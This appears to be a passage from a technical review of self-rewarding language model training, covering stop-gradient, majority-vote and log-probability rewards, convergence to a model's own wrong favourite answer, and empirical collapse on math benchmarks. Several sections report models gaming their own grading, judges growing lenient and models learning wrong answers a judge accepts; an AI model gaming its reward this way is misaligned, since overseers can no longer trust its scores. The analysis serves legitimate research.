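Only two of Ponce and colleagues' results apply to deep, nonlinear networks. The first is that the procedure does not minimize any smooth function. The second is that if training converges, it generally converges to something other than the collapsed minimum, but their own video runs did not appear to converge.

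The other mathematical results are for simpler systems. Those on the collapse threshold, the trade-offs in the speed of the predictor and the teacher, the certainty of collapse without stop-gradient and the stability of the healthy states all apply to linear networks. In the model of Tian and colleagues, collapse means that the weights shrink to zero. SimSiam and BYOL rescale every output to length 1, so in them collapse means that all outputs point the same way. Yao and colleagues derived their rates for vectors that move freely, without weight decay or momentum. They also simulated a linear network and found the same two stages, but they have no proof for that case.

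The assumption of a symmetric predictor is the most problematic, because ordinary predictors are not symmetric and do much better without an EMA teacher than symmetric ones do. Something about the asymmetry protects the encoder, but Tian and colleagues left its analysis to later work. None of these proofs shows that a deep encoder with random starting weights will learn a useful representation. For deep networks, the absence of collapse in SimSiam is still an empirical observation, as Chen and He called it.

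## Does stop-gradient protect a language model that rewards itself?

Stop-gradient mostly does not protect a language model that rewards itself. In an image encoder, it removes the part of the update that causes collapse, but when a language model is rewarded for agreeing with itself, it leaves in place the part that narrows the model's answers. Stop-gradient does prevent the model from directly learning to grade more generously. However, the same weights produce the answers and the grades, so training the answers can still change the grading.

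### What corresponds to what

Besides a slow teacher, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a second idea from image methods in *Co-rewarding*. They use two wordings of a question much as image researchers use two views of a photograph. The full comparison looks like this:

| Image encoder | Language model | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Target branch | Judge | An encoder can match its target and stop. A policy can keep raising its expected score until the top-scoring answers have all the probability. |
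| EMA target | Slowly updated judge | A slow image target is at worst uninformative. A slow judge can be wrong, and its slowness then preserves the error. |
| Two views of a photograph | Two wordings of a question | Two crops always come from the same photograph. A paraphrase can change the right answer, and both wordings can lead to the same mistake. |
| Weight decay | KL penalty | Weight decay pulls toward zero, which is the collapsed state in the linear models. A KL penalty pulls toward a reference policy that usually still gives varied answers. |
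| Predictor | No clear counterpart | Nothing between the policy and its reward can absorb the pressure to narrow. |
| Same output for every picture | Same answer every time to one prompt | A collapsed encoder cannot tell pictures apart. A collapsed policy can still answer different prompts differently, and even correctly. |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the paraphrase method. The current policy still votes on the labels for both wordings, so the labels depend on the model they are used to train.

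The most serious gap in the comparison with BYOL and SimSiam is that a language model that rewards itself has no predictor. Both methods collapse without one, even with stop-gradient, so the comparison gives little reason to expect that stop-gradient alone will protect a language model.

### A reward for agreement

A small calculation shows what stop-gradient does to a policy. Suppose the model answers "What is 48 − 12 × 3?" with 108, 12 and 84, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its favorite answer is wrong. Each answer $i$ has an adjustable score $z_i$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Raising one logit makes its own answer likelier and the others less likely:

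$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i}=p_j\big(\mathbf 1[i=j]-p_i\big)$$

Let the reward for an answer be the probability that another sample agrees with it, so $r_i=p_i$. The expected reward is then $S=\sum_j p_j^2$. With stop-gradient, the program treats the rewards as constants, and the logits move at the rate

$$\sum_j r_j\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i}=p_i\Big(r_i-\sum_j p_j r_j\Big)=p_i(p_i-S)$$

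Without stop-gradient, the program differentiates the whole of $S$:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_i}=\sum_j 2p_j\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i}=2p_i(p_i-S)$$

Stop-gradient exactly halves the gradient of agreement without changing its direction. Agreement involves two samples, the answer and the one it is compared with, and they play the same role in the formula, so they contribute equally to the gradient. Stop-gradient blocks only one of these contributions.

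In the example, $S=0.25+0.09+0.04=0.38$. With stop-gradient, the three logits change at rates of 0.06, −0.024 and −0.036, so the wrong answer, 108, gains probability and the right one loses it. With a learning rate of 1, one update raises the probability of 108 from 50 to 52.2 percent with stop-gradient and to 54.4 percent without it. In the limit of small steps, stop-gradient halves the policy's speed but doesn't change its path.

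Developers routinely change the training speed by much more than a factor of two. GRPO, for example, divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.125 here, and so makes all three rates eight times as large. The factor of two matters more when training includes a KL penalty, because stop-gradient halves the reward's contribution to the gradient but not the penalty's. Training with stop-gradient and a penalty coefficient $\beta$ therefore follows the same path as training without stop-gradient and with a coefficient of $2\beta$, so developers can get the same protection by doubling $\beta$ instead.

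*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) uses the same stop-gradient formula to study how self-consistency training collapses. In *Confidence Is All You Need*, Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025) use the sum of squared probabilities as the objective of a working method. They take the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model, and their gradient formula is the stop-gradient half of the true gradient. The objective is highest when the model gives a single response every time, as they point out, and stop-gradient does not change that.

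### Log-probabilities, votes and self-certainty

Some methods reward an answer by its log-probability, $r_i=\log p_i$. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, use this as a simplified stand-in for a model's opinion of its own answers, and take the log-probabilities from the model as it stood at the start of the round. If the reward comes from the current model instead, the term that stop-gradient blocks is

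$$\sum_i p_i\nabla\log p_i=\sum_i\nabla p_i=\nabla 1=0$$

Stop-gradient changes nothing on average. The term it removes is the sum of the changes in the probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. For the logit of 108, the three contributions are $0.5\times0.5$, $-0.3\times0.5$ and $-0.2\times0.5$. The remaining term still raises the leader's logit and lowers the other two, with rates of 0.168, −0.052 and −0.116.

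*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) tests the same identity in a real model by training it on its own answers without any reward, which is the case $r_i=1$. When the model made a single pass over exact samples, its entropy, the spread of its probabilities, rose only from 0.292 to 0.296 over four rounds. The usual recipe, which used each sample twice and never sampled the unlikeliest tokens, steadily lowered its entropy. Repetition caused most of the drop, and leaving out the unlikely tokens caused the rest. So a term that is zero in theory may not be zero in a run that reuses or filters its samples.

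The identity also raises doubts about a variant that Li and colleagues recommend, which adds a constant, such as 0.1, to each response's probability before using it as a weight. A response of several hundred tokens usually has a probability far below 0.1, so the constant probably makes up nearly all of the weight, yet its average effect is zero if the samples are exact. Their method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 51.4 to 72.6 percent. In any runs that used this variant, the reward for agreement may have contributed little to the gain.

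Majority votes give stop-gradient nothing to block, because a counted vote has no gradient. One could object that the *chance* of winning a vote does change smoothly with the parameters. But including that slope needn't make a difference. Suppose there are two possible answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and three samples vote. A sampled answer wins unless both other samples disagree with it, so its chance of a reward is $1-(1-p_i)^2$, or 0.84 for the leader and 0.64 for the other. The blocked term for the leader's logit is

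$$0.6\times(2\times0.4\times0.24)-0.4\times(2\times0.6\times0.24)=0$$

where 0.24 is $0.6\times0.4$, the rate at which the probabilities change with the logit. If ties are possible, something is left over. With two voters and ties broken at random, the blocked term is as large as the unblocked one and points the same way, as it did for agreement.

Self-certainty, the measure used by Zhao and colleagues, depends instead on the model's whole distribution at each token, regardless of which token it picks. If answers are one token long, every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, so with stop-gradient the expected update is zero. Without stop-gradient, the gradient of the reward itself changes the logit of answer $i$ at the rate $p_i-1/n$, where $p_i$ is that answer's probability and $n$ is the number of possible answers. This sharpens the policy.

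| Reward | Rates with stop-gradient | What stop-gradient blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.060, −0.024, −0.036 | 0.060, −0.024, −0.036 |
| Log-probability | 0.168, −0.052, −0.116 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Majority vote in a very large group | 0.250, −0.150, −0.100 | Nothing |
| Self-certainty, one-token answers | 0, 0, 0 | 0.167, −0.033, −0.133 |

The protection in the last row mostly disappears with longer answers. The model's early tokens then affect how confidently it predicts the later ones, so it can raise its reward by choosing openings that lead to predictable text. Stop-gradient does not block this, because the increase comes from which answer the model chooses.

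### How far the calculations reach

All of these rates are exact averages. A real update uses a handful of samples and can move the other way by chance.

The rates also assume a single prompt whose logits can move freely. In a network, the same parameters are used for every prompt, so an update on one question can raise or lower the probability of an answer to another, and the leading answer need not gain probability on every prompt. The comparisons between the blocked and unblocked terms don't depend on this assumption, because the steps $\nabla\sum_i p_i^2=2\sum_i p_i\nabla p_i$ and $\sum_i\nabla p_i=0$ hold for any differentiable network and for averages over many prompts. Stop-gradient therefore still exactly halves the expected gradient when the reward is agreement and leaves it unchanged when the reward is log-probability.

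### Why the encoder is different

In Tian and colleagues' one-weight model, the encoder's gradient has two terms, and stop-gradient blocks one of them. With a noise variance of 1, a predictor weight of 0.4 and no weight decay, the remaining term makes the encoder's weight grow at 8 percent of its size per unit of time. The blocked term would shrink the weight at 160 percent, so removing stop-gradient would make the weight collapse rapidly instead of growing slowly.

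An encoder can lower its loss by improving its guesses or by making all targets alike, and stop-gradient blocks only the second way. Useful learning and collapse can't be separated like this when a policy is rewarded for agreement, because the policy earns the reward by giving the popular answer more often, which is also how it collapses. The result of repeating the update for many rounds depends on the starting probabilities and any opposing terms.

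### When the model grades through a separate prompt

The calculations so far concern rewards computed from the probabilities of the answers themselves. A model that grades its own essays writes both an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and, in reply to a grading prompt, a verdict $v$ containing a grade $g$. The same parameters produce both texts, so the gradient of the expected grade again has two parts:

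$$\nabla_\theta\mathbb E[g]=\mathbb E\big[g\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb E\big[g\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y)\big]$$

The part with $y$ makes highly graded answers more likely, while the part with $v$ makes generous verdicts more likely, whatever the answer. Suppose the only grades are 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the judge passes 108 with probability 0.7. The part with $v$ then raises the logit of "pass" at a rate of $0.7\times0.3=0.21$, even though 108 is wrong. Stop-gradient removes the part with $v$, so training no longer directly makes the judge more lenient.

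In ordinary self-rewarding, no gradient flows back to the model through its grades, even without stop-gradient, because the grades are written text. Developers have to add that direct path by also training on the verdicts. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a method for making a model's behavior consistent with its own descriptions of it, uses a two-part gradient of this kind. It also offers versions that train only one side, for example to improve a model's behavior while keeping its stated principles from drifting.

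Shared weights leave an indirect path open. Let $u$ be the log-odds that the model passes some other answer, $\eta$ the learning rate and $A$ the advantage of answer $y$. After one small update on $y$ alone, the judge changes by about

$$\Delta u\approx\eta A\;\nabla_\theta u\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

If answering and grading used separate parameters, the product of the two gradients would be zero and the judge would stay the same. In a single model, the product generally isn't zero. For instance, training a model to write confident solutions might also make it more likely to write "this is correct" when it grades one. The product can also be negative, which makes the judge stricter. The direction has to be measured because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

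A more lenient judge does not necessarily harm training. If the judge gives every answer one extra point, GRPO cancels the point when it subtracts the group average, and DPO still trains on the same winner and loser. Leniency does harm when it favors some wrong answers over right ones, or when so many answers get the top grade that the judge can no longer separate them.

### Has anyone measured the change?

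*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) shows what can happen when developers train the judge on its own verdicts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model graded its answers out of five, then compared pairs of its own verdicts and chose the better one. In the first two of four rounds, the researchers trained it on the preferred verdicts as well as the preferred answers. After this training, the average grade it gave to a set of answers from the original model had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7. Better writing cannot explain the rise, because the original model wrote all the answers. When two verdicts gave different grades, the model preferred the one with the higher grade 63 percent of the time in the first round and 98 percent in the second. Its rankings did not get worse, though. Its agreement with GPT-4 on which of two answers was better rose from 51.5 percent before the first round to 57.4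 percent after the fourth.

In a control from the same experiment, the model trained only on its answers, which leaves just the indirect path. Its agreement with GPT-4 was 51.5 percent at the start and 56.5, 52.7, 55.7 and 53.0 percent after each of the four rounds. With only 170 pairs, chance alone could move these figures by about four points. They show no steady change in the judge, but they measure how it ranks answers, so they could miss a general rise in leniency.

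*DRACO* (2026) comes closest to measuring the indirect path. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model to complete tasks in simulated apps, while a frozen outside judge, GPT-5.4, checked each attempt against a list of criteria. The trained model's own grading never affected its reward. Afterwards, *DRACO* gave the same grading prompts to the version of the model from one step before each batch of attempts. In the first quarter of training, the model passed 22.1 percent of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed, and in the last quarter it passed 34.9 percent. The opposite error, failing a criterion that GPT-5.4 had passed, stayed below 5 percent throughout.

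A judge that grows more lenient through shared weights would produce this pattern, but so could changes in the attempts and criteria during training. GPT-5.4 marked 31.5 percent of the criteria as failed in the first quarter and 23.8 percent in the last, so the remaining failures may have been harder to spot. GPT-5.4 can also be wrong. A cleaner test would have every checkpoint judge the same answers, with known mistakes.

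If the indirect path did much damage, freezing the judge should help, because a frozen judge cannot change at all. In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with either a frozen judge or the current model as judge. The judge wrote down what each answer lacked, and a program turned the critique into a score. In 1,000 comparisons with the original model, the version trained with the frozen judge won 52.0 percent and the other version won 51.3 percent. The difference is well within chance, and neither version clearly beat the original, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal a benefit from freezing.

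*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that self-rewarding can go badly wrong even when the judge does not change. A 4-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, graded its own answers and trained on the resulting pairs. After two rounds, the share of its answers that it accepted had risen from 72 to 94 percent, while its accuracy stayed near 20 percent. Zhou then gave the wrong answers from before and after training to the original, frozen judge, which accepted 65 percent of the earlier ones and 89 percent of the later ones. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 44 to 93 percent. The model had learned to give wrong answers that the original judge was more likely to accept, and stop-gradient does not prevent this because training can still change which answers the model gives.

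## What does repeated self-rewarding converge to?

In the mathematical models that researchers have solved, repeated self-rewarding usually converges on the answer the language model already preferred. Training pushes that answer's probability toward 100 percent, even if it is wrong. Researchers disagree about whether to call this collapse or success because they measure different things.

### How each round multiplies the odds

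Suppose a model answers "What is 48 − 12 × 3?" with 108 in 40 percent of its samples, with the right answer, 12, in 35 percent, and with 84 in 25 percent. A large group of samples votes, so 108 earns a reward of 1 and the other answers earn 0. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z$. The probability of 108 is therefore multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}/Z$ and that of every other answer by $1/Z$. If $p_k$ is the probability of the majority answer before round $k$, the $Z$ cancels in the odds:

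$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

He et al. derive this update for the case where the optimizer trains to the optimum for one vote and the resulting policy becomes the next reference policy. We can call this a full round. With $\beta=1$, each full round multiplies the odds of 108 by 2.72, so its probability rises from 40 percent to 64, 83, 93, 97 and 99 percent over five rounds.

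If the developers keep the original reference policy, 108 stops rising at 64 percent, because every later round in which it wins the vote has the same optimum. Updating the reference has the same effect as weakening the penalty over time. Five rounds at $\beta=1$ with an updated reference multiply the odds by $e^5$, as does one round at $\beta=0.2$ with a fixed reference.

### A theorem about collapse, and what its proof needs

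In practice, training makes one small update per vote and then votes again. He and colleagues' convergence theorem covers this case under two assumptions:

- The majority answer never changes.
- Every update raises the majority answer's probability.

By the theorem, this probability converges to 1, and the share of all other answers eventually shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per update. The policy converges to the reference policy restricted to responses that end in the original majority answer.

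The second assumption is too weak for this conclusion. A probability that goes from 40 to 50, 55, 57.5 percent and so on rises at every update but never passes 60 percent. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition. Let $s_k$ be the fraction of the distance to the full-round optimum that update $k$ covers. The proof requires every $s_k$ to stay above some fixed positive number. The share of the other answers, $\epsilon_k=1-p_k$, then follows

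$$\epsilon_{k+1}=\epsilon_k\left[1-s_k\,\frac{(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,p_k}{1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,p_k}\right]$$

With $\beta=1$, the fraction in the brackets is 0.41 when the majority answer has 40 percent, and it rises toward 0.63 as that answer's share approaches 100 percent. The published proof uses the final value as a lower bound for the whole run, but the fraction is smallest at the start. The conclusion still holds with the starting value as the bound. If every update covers a tenth of the distance, each one removes at least 4.1 percent of what is left, which is enough for convergence.

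The stated rate is correct only for full rounds. With $\beta=1$, a late full round leaves 37 percent of the remaining share, while an update that moves a tenth of the way to the full round's result leaves 94 percent. Shrinking that share from 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes between two and three full rounds, or about 35 of the smaller updates.

Ordinary gradient steps may not meet the stronger condition. For two possible answers with separate logits, an update with exact gradients and a learning rate of 1 raises the probability $p$ of the more likely answer by about $2p^2(1-p)^2$. When $p$ is 99 percent, that covers 3.1 percent of the distance to the full-round optimum, and at 99.9 percent it covers only 0.3 percent. The probability still converges to 1, because these fractions shrink slowly enough for their sum to be infinite, but the other answer's probability falls roughly as $1/k$ over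 $k$ updates rather than geometrically.

The description of the final policy has the same limitation. After full rounds, the different derivations of 108 keep their original proportions, so the policy settles on one answer but still varies its wording. Gradient steps on separate logits favor the more likely derivations. If one derivation of 108 has a probability of 0.3 and another 0.1, the first one's logit rises three times as fast, so the wording becomes less varied too.

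### When a close runner-up wins

The theorem's other assumption, a stable majority, depends on the number of samples per vote. He and colleagues tested it on four problems with 1,024 samples per vote, and the majority answer never changed in 50 updates. They argue that even eight samples give reasonable stability, but this depends on how close the top answers are in probability. Suppose two answers have probabilities of 55 and 45 percent. With 1,024 samples, the less likely answer wins fewer than one vote in a thousand. With eight samples and ties broken at random, it wins 39 percent of votes. After such a win, a full round at $\beta=1$ would raise its probability from 45 to 69 percent, making it the new favorite.

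*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two errors. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or the majority in a finite group of samples may pick a different one. Larger groups reduce only the second error. When the most likely answer is wrong, larger groups also make it less likely that the vote will reward the right answer by chance.

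With small updates, the early votes decide the race together. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, worked out the odds for two close leaders. If every answer has its own logit and the effective learning rate $\eta$ is small,

$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_1-z_2}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

Here $z_1-z_2$ is the initial gap between the two logits, $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In simulations of one question with groups of eight, the answer that started second won 30 percent of the runs. By the formula, quartering the learning rate would cut that to about 15 percent. The last change of lead usually came long before either answer reached 95 percent, the level at which Hwang and colleagues count a question as locked in.

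In a network, the answers share parameters, so an update that lowers a third answer's logit also changes the logits of the two most likely answers, usually by different amounts. This can make the model converge to the answer that was initially second most likely, even without sampling noise. Hwang and Hwang proved that almost every starting point converges to its initially most likely answer when exploration is too weak, but their model gives each answer its own logit.

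Hwang and colleagues tested their account on multiple-choice questions with three language models. They measured how updates to one answer affect the others, and fixed their predictions before training. Their predictions of which answer each question would lock into were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. In the groups of questions that they kept training for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in and none later switched. All the answers were single letters, and the outcome may be less predictable when the answers are long derivations. Still, these results mean that the loop doesn't always lock in the initial favorite. When two answers start close together, the one it locks in depends partly on chance.

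### The same process described as success

With the log-probability reward of Fu and colleagues, the current model also serves as the reference policy. Putting $r=\log\pi_t$ into the general solution gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, each round squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. For the arithmetic question, the probability of the wrong favorite, 108, develops as follows:

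| Full rounds | Vote, updated reference | Vote, fixed reference | Log-probability, updated reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 46% |
| 2 | 83% | 64% | 58% |
| 3 | 93% | 64% | 73% |
| 4 | 97% | 64% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 64% | 99% |

The log-probability reward sharpens the policy slowly at first and then faster, because the difference between two log-probabilities grows as the policy sharpens, whereas a vote favors the leading answer by one point in every round. A fixed reference also protects less against this reward. If the current model supplies the log-probabilities and the reference stays fixed, the starting probabilities are raised to a power that changes from round to round. At $\beta=2$ the power settles at 2, and the probability of 108 levels off at 46 percent. At $\beta=1$ the power grows by one every round, so the probability of 108 approaches 100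 percent.

To measure progress, Fu and colleagues define the *policy condition number*

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's own most likely response to prompt $x$. If that response has a probability of 0.5 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, $\kappa$ is the average of 2 and 10, or 6. It can be enormous for long responses. If the model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003, and $\kappa$ is about 38,000.

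Their first result is a limit on what a single round can do. In the worst case, the share of prompts on which training fails is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce, and smaller logarithmic factors are left out. Failure means that the most likely response gets a probability of one half or less. Above one half, a model that always picks the likeliest next token is certain to produce that response, and below one half it may miss it. An unconfident starting model therefore needs many samples, and halving the bound takes four times as many.

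As worded, the bound concerns the *new* model's most likely response, which can't be right for every algorithm. An algorithm that ignored its samples and returned a model that gives one fixed sentence for every prompt would never fail. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) had already proved a closely related bound about the *starting* model's most likely response. That version makes sense, because finding this response takes many samples when the starting model spreads its probability over many responses.

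Fu and colleagues' second result concerns repeated rounds. They show that $\kappa$ approaches a stable level $U$:

$$\kappa_T\le U+q^T(\kappa_0-U),\qquad q\approx\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

From this they derive their main guarantee. With high probability, the share of prompts on which the final model's favorite has a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n}\left(\sqrt{1/c}+\sqrt{\kappa_0\,q^{\,T-1}}\right)$$

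The minimum confidence $c$ is the lowest probability that the favorite response has on any prompt in any round. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favorite and the runner-up across all prompts and rounds. The starting model's influence appears only in the $\kappa_0$ term, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds $T$, so Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model.

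The assumptions greatly weaken that conclusion. The minimum in $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, and the term that shrinks is never larger than the one that stays. If $c=0.01$ and $n=10{,}000$, the bracketed term is at most 20 after one round, 13 after two and 10.9 after three, and it never falls below 10, so the rounds after the first improve the bound by at most a factor of two. If the weakest favorite is a 100-token response like the one above, the bound exceeds 1 at $n=10{,}000$ and is uninformative, since a share of prompts can't exceed 1.

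The theorem also requires a KL penalty of at most about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.01 for 10,000 samples. A single exact round with a penalty this weak would raise the probability of 108 from 40 percent to more than 99.999 percent. Sampling error is then the main thing that keeps the model from becoming completely certain.

None of these quantities depends on correctness. The best possible condition number is 1, and a model reaches it by giving one response every time. In the arithmetic example, five rounds of the log-probability reward lower $\kappa$ from 2.5 to about 1.01, while accuracy falls from 35 percent to about 1 percent. The guarantee doesn't prevent a flawed model from collapsing by amplifying its own biases, because a model that has fully amplified a bias satisfies it. Fu and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a safeguard against such collapse, though they acknowledge that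 the early rounds don't fit any outside preference. The theorem by He and colleagues describes much the same movement toward the model's favorite response, but they compare that response with the truth.

### When sharpening helps

Huang and colleagues call this process *sharpening* and ask when it is useful. They define a sharpened model as one that puts most of its probability on the responses with the highest self-reward, which can be a log-probability, a vote or a written grade. The simplest way to sharpen, which needs no training, is to have the model write $N$ responses and keep the one with the highest self-reward. Training the model on responses selected this way teaches it to produce them on the first attempt.

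A model's most likely complete response can be hard to find, even for the model itself. Suppose a response starts with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4. Five equally likely continuations follow A, so each of those responses has a probability of 0.12. One continuation of B has a probability of 0.9, so that response has a probability of 0.36. A model that picks the most likely token at each step starts with A and misses the most likely response. In the worst case, finding the most likely response is computationally intractable, although calculating the probability of any given response is easy.

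With majority-vote rewards, sampled accuracy converges to the share of prompts on which the most common answer was right at the start, provided that each prompt's most common answer stays the same and the prompts don't influence one another. Suppose that on six prompts out of ten the right answer is the most common, with 40 percent of samples, and on the other four it comes second, with 35 percent. Accuracy then rises from 38 to 60 percent. If the right answer leads on only three of the ten prompts, with the same percentages, accuracy falls from 36.5 to 30 percent. In a network, training on one prompt also changes the answers to others, so real runs can do better or worse than this.

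Confidence has to track correctness within each prompt, and a good correlation across all prompts can mislead. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 90 percent of the time and a hard one 40 percent of the time, and gives a single wrong answer to each otherwise. Across samples from both questions, right responses have an average probability of 0.75 and wrong ones 0.53, so confidence seems to predict correctness. But sharpening lowers overall accuracy from 65 to 50 percent, because accuracy rises to 100 percent on the easy question and falls from 40 percent to zero on the hard one.

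Huang and colleagues found that correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities in every combination of model and task they tested. This evidence is pooled, and their selection experiments test the condition more directly. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most likely of 50 responses always beat drawing a single response at random. It did better than picking the most likely token at each step on some combinations and worse on others. Some models were too weak for their log-probabilities to be a good guide. In other cases, the selection favored short responses that skipped the reasoning.

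Two models were also trained on the selected responses. After training, Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, beat the original model, which chose its answers token by token, by 19.2 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, but by only 1.8 percent on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they somewhat overstate the improvement.

### Can a closed loop teach a model anything?

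One objection to self-improvement comes from information theory. Let $A$ stand for the right answers, $\theta_0$ for the starting model and $\theta_T$ for the model after $T$ rounds. If the loop receives nothing from outside except random numbers, the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(A;\theta_T)\le I(A;\theta_0)$$

where $I$ measures how much the model's parameters reveal about the answers. No amount of self-training can raise it. In practice, the prompts also come from outside and can carry some information, but they don't include the answers.

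Huang and colleagues accept the inequality and reply that the gain is computational. A model may contain knowledge that it can't easily use. For example, a model that can multiply has all the information it needs to find the factors of 8,633, but it may not find them. If it proposes 89 and 97, it can check them by multiplying. Training on the proposals that pass this check would make the model better at factoring without adding any information about arithmetic. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, 50 samples almost always included a right answer, so a good enough judge could almost always have selected one.

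Whether self-training helps therefore depends on whether the model recognizes good answers better than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define this *generation-verification gap* as the gain in quality from reweighting the model's answers by its own verdicts. Let $u$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $w$ be the weight that the judge gives it. For a single prompt, the gap is

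$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[wu]}{\mathbb{E}[w]}-\mathbb{E}[u]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

The share of right answers rises exactly when the judge gives right answers more weight, on average, than wrong ones. Suppose 35 percent of the answers are right, and the judge accepts 80 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Right answers then make up 52 percent of those accepted. A judge that accepts 50 percent of the right answers and 70 percent of the wrong ones lowers the share to 28 percent.

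Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three sources of the gap. Checking a solution can take less computation than finding it, recognizing a fact can be easier than recalling it, and a reader can appreciate prose that they couldn't write. To study the second, they trained models from four families on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to judge a proposed answer before they could give it, and later training on other facts damaged recall more than recognition. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on real stock prices and basketball scores.

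This is good evidence that models can recognize facts they can't yet produce, but self-rewarding is a harder task. Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the wrong answers themselves, whereas a model in a self-rewarding loop has to reject wrong answers that it found plausible enough to give. Recognition can also fail after a model is taught something new, which matters for repeated training. When they taught the models a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too.

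Song and colleagues tested models on their own answers and got less encouraging results. They sampled 128 responses per prompt and had the same model judge each one. On mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers under almost every grading method, although they could solve some of the problems. Larger models did gain when they reasoned before grading. Relative to the room left for improvement, the gain grew with the computation used in pretraining. On factual questions, most models gained nothing.

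Even a useful judge eventually stops improving the model. Suppose the judge with the 17-point gain always gives the same verdict on the same response. Once training has removed every answer it rejects, accuracy stays at 52 percent, and the other 48 percent of answers are mistakes the judge accepts. When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle with the updated model as judge, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, at a similar rate regardless of model size, and the answers became less varied.

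## What happens in training runs where the answers can be checked?

On mathematics problems, self-rewarding usually works well at first, sometimes as well as training on the right answers. If training continues on a large set of problems, accuracy usually falls while the reward the model gives itself keeps rising.

Mathematics is the best test because researchers have an answer key that they can withhold from training. They can train two copies of a model identically, except that one learns from its own rewards and the other from rewards based on the key. They can also use the key to check at every step how many of the model's own rewards are wrong.

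### Comparing the reward with the truth

Suppose eight samples for "What is 48 − 12 × 3?" give 108 five times, 12 twice and 84 once. The vote rewards 108, so the average self-reward is 5/8. The answer key would reward 12, for an average of 2/8. He et al. also track *reward accuracy*, the share of responses that get the same reward from the vote as from the key. Here it is only 1/8, because 84 is the only answer that gets the same reward from both, a 0.

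Reward accuracy can be high even when the model is wrong. If it gave eight different wrong answers, the program would pick one of them as the label and correctly give the other seven a 0, so reward accuracy would be 87.5 percent. Reward accuracy comes close to zero when the most common answer is wrong and hardly any response gives a different wrong answer. If the correct answer is 12, reward accuracy would be zero for five 108s and three 12s, and also for eight 108s.

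### A rise, then a fall

He et al. ran most of their experiments on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without post-training, and DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. They used GRPO with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. They tested the model on three American contests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023). With majority-vote rewards, the model at first matched or beat a copy trained on the right answers. Later, its self-reward kept rising while its reward accuracy and test scores fell.

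He and colleagues varied four settings for each of five self-generated rewards to test whether bad settings had caused the fall. The settings greatly affected when the model collapsed. With majority-vote rewards, it collapsed within 180 steps when trained on 32 responses per problem and within 220 steps on 16. With eight or fewer, it stayed stable for a full pass through the data. Making many small updates from one batch of samples led to collapse within 20 steps, probably because the rewards came from a model that had since changed. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. When they combined the most stable settings and kept training, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

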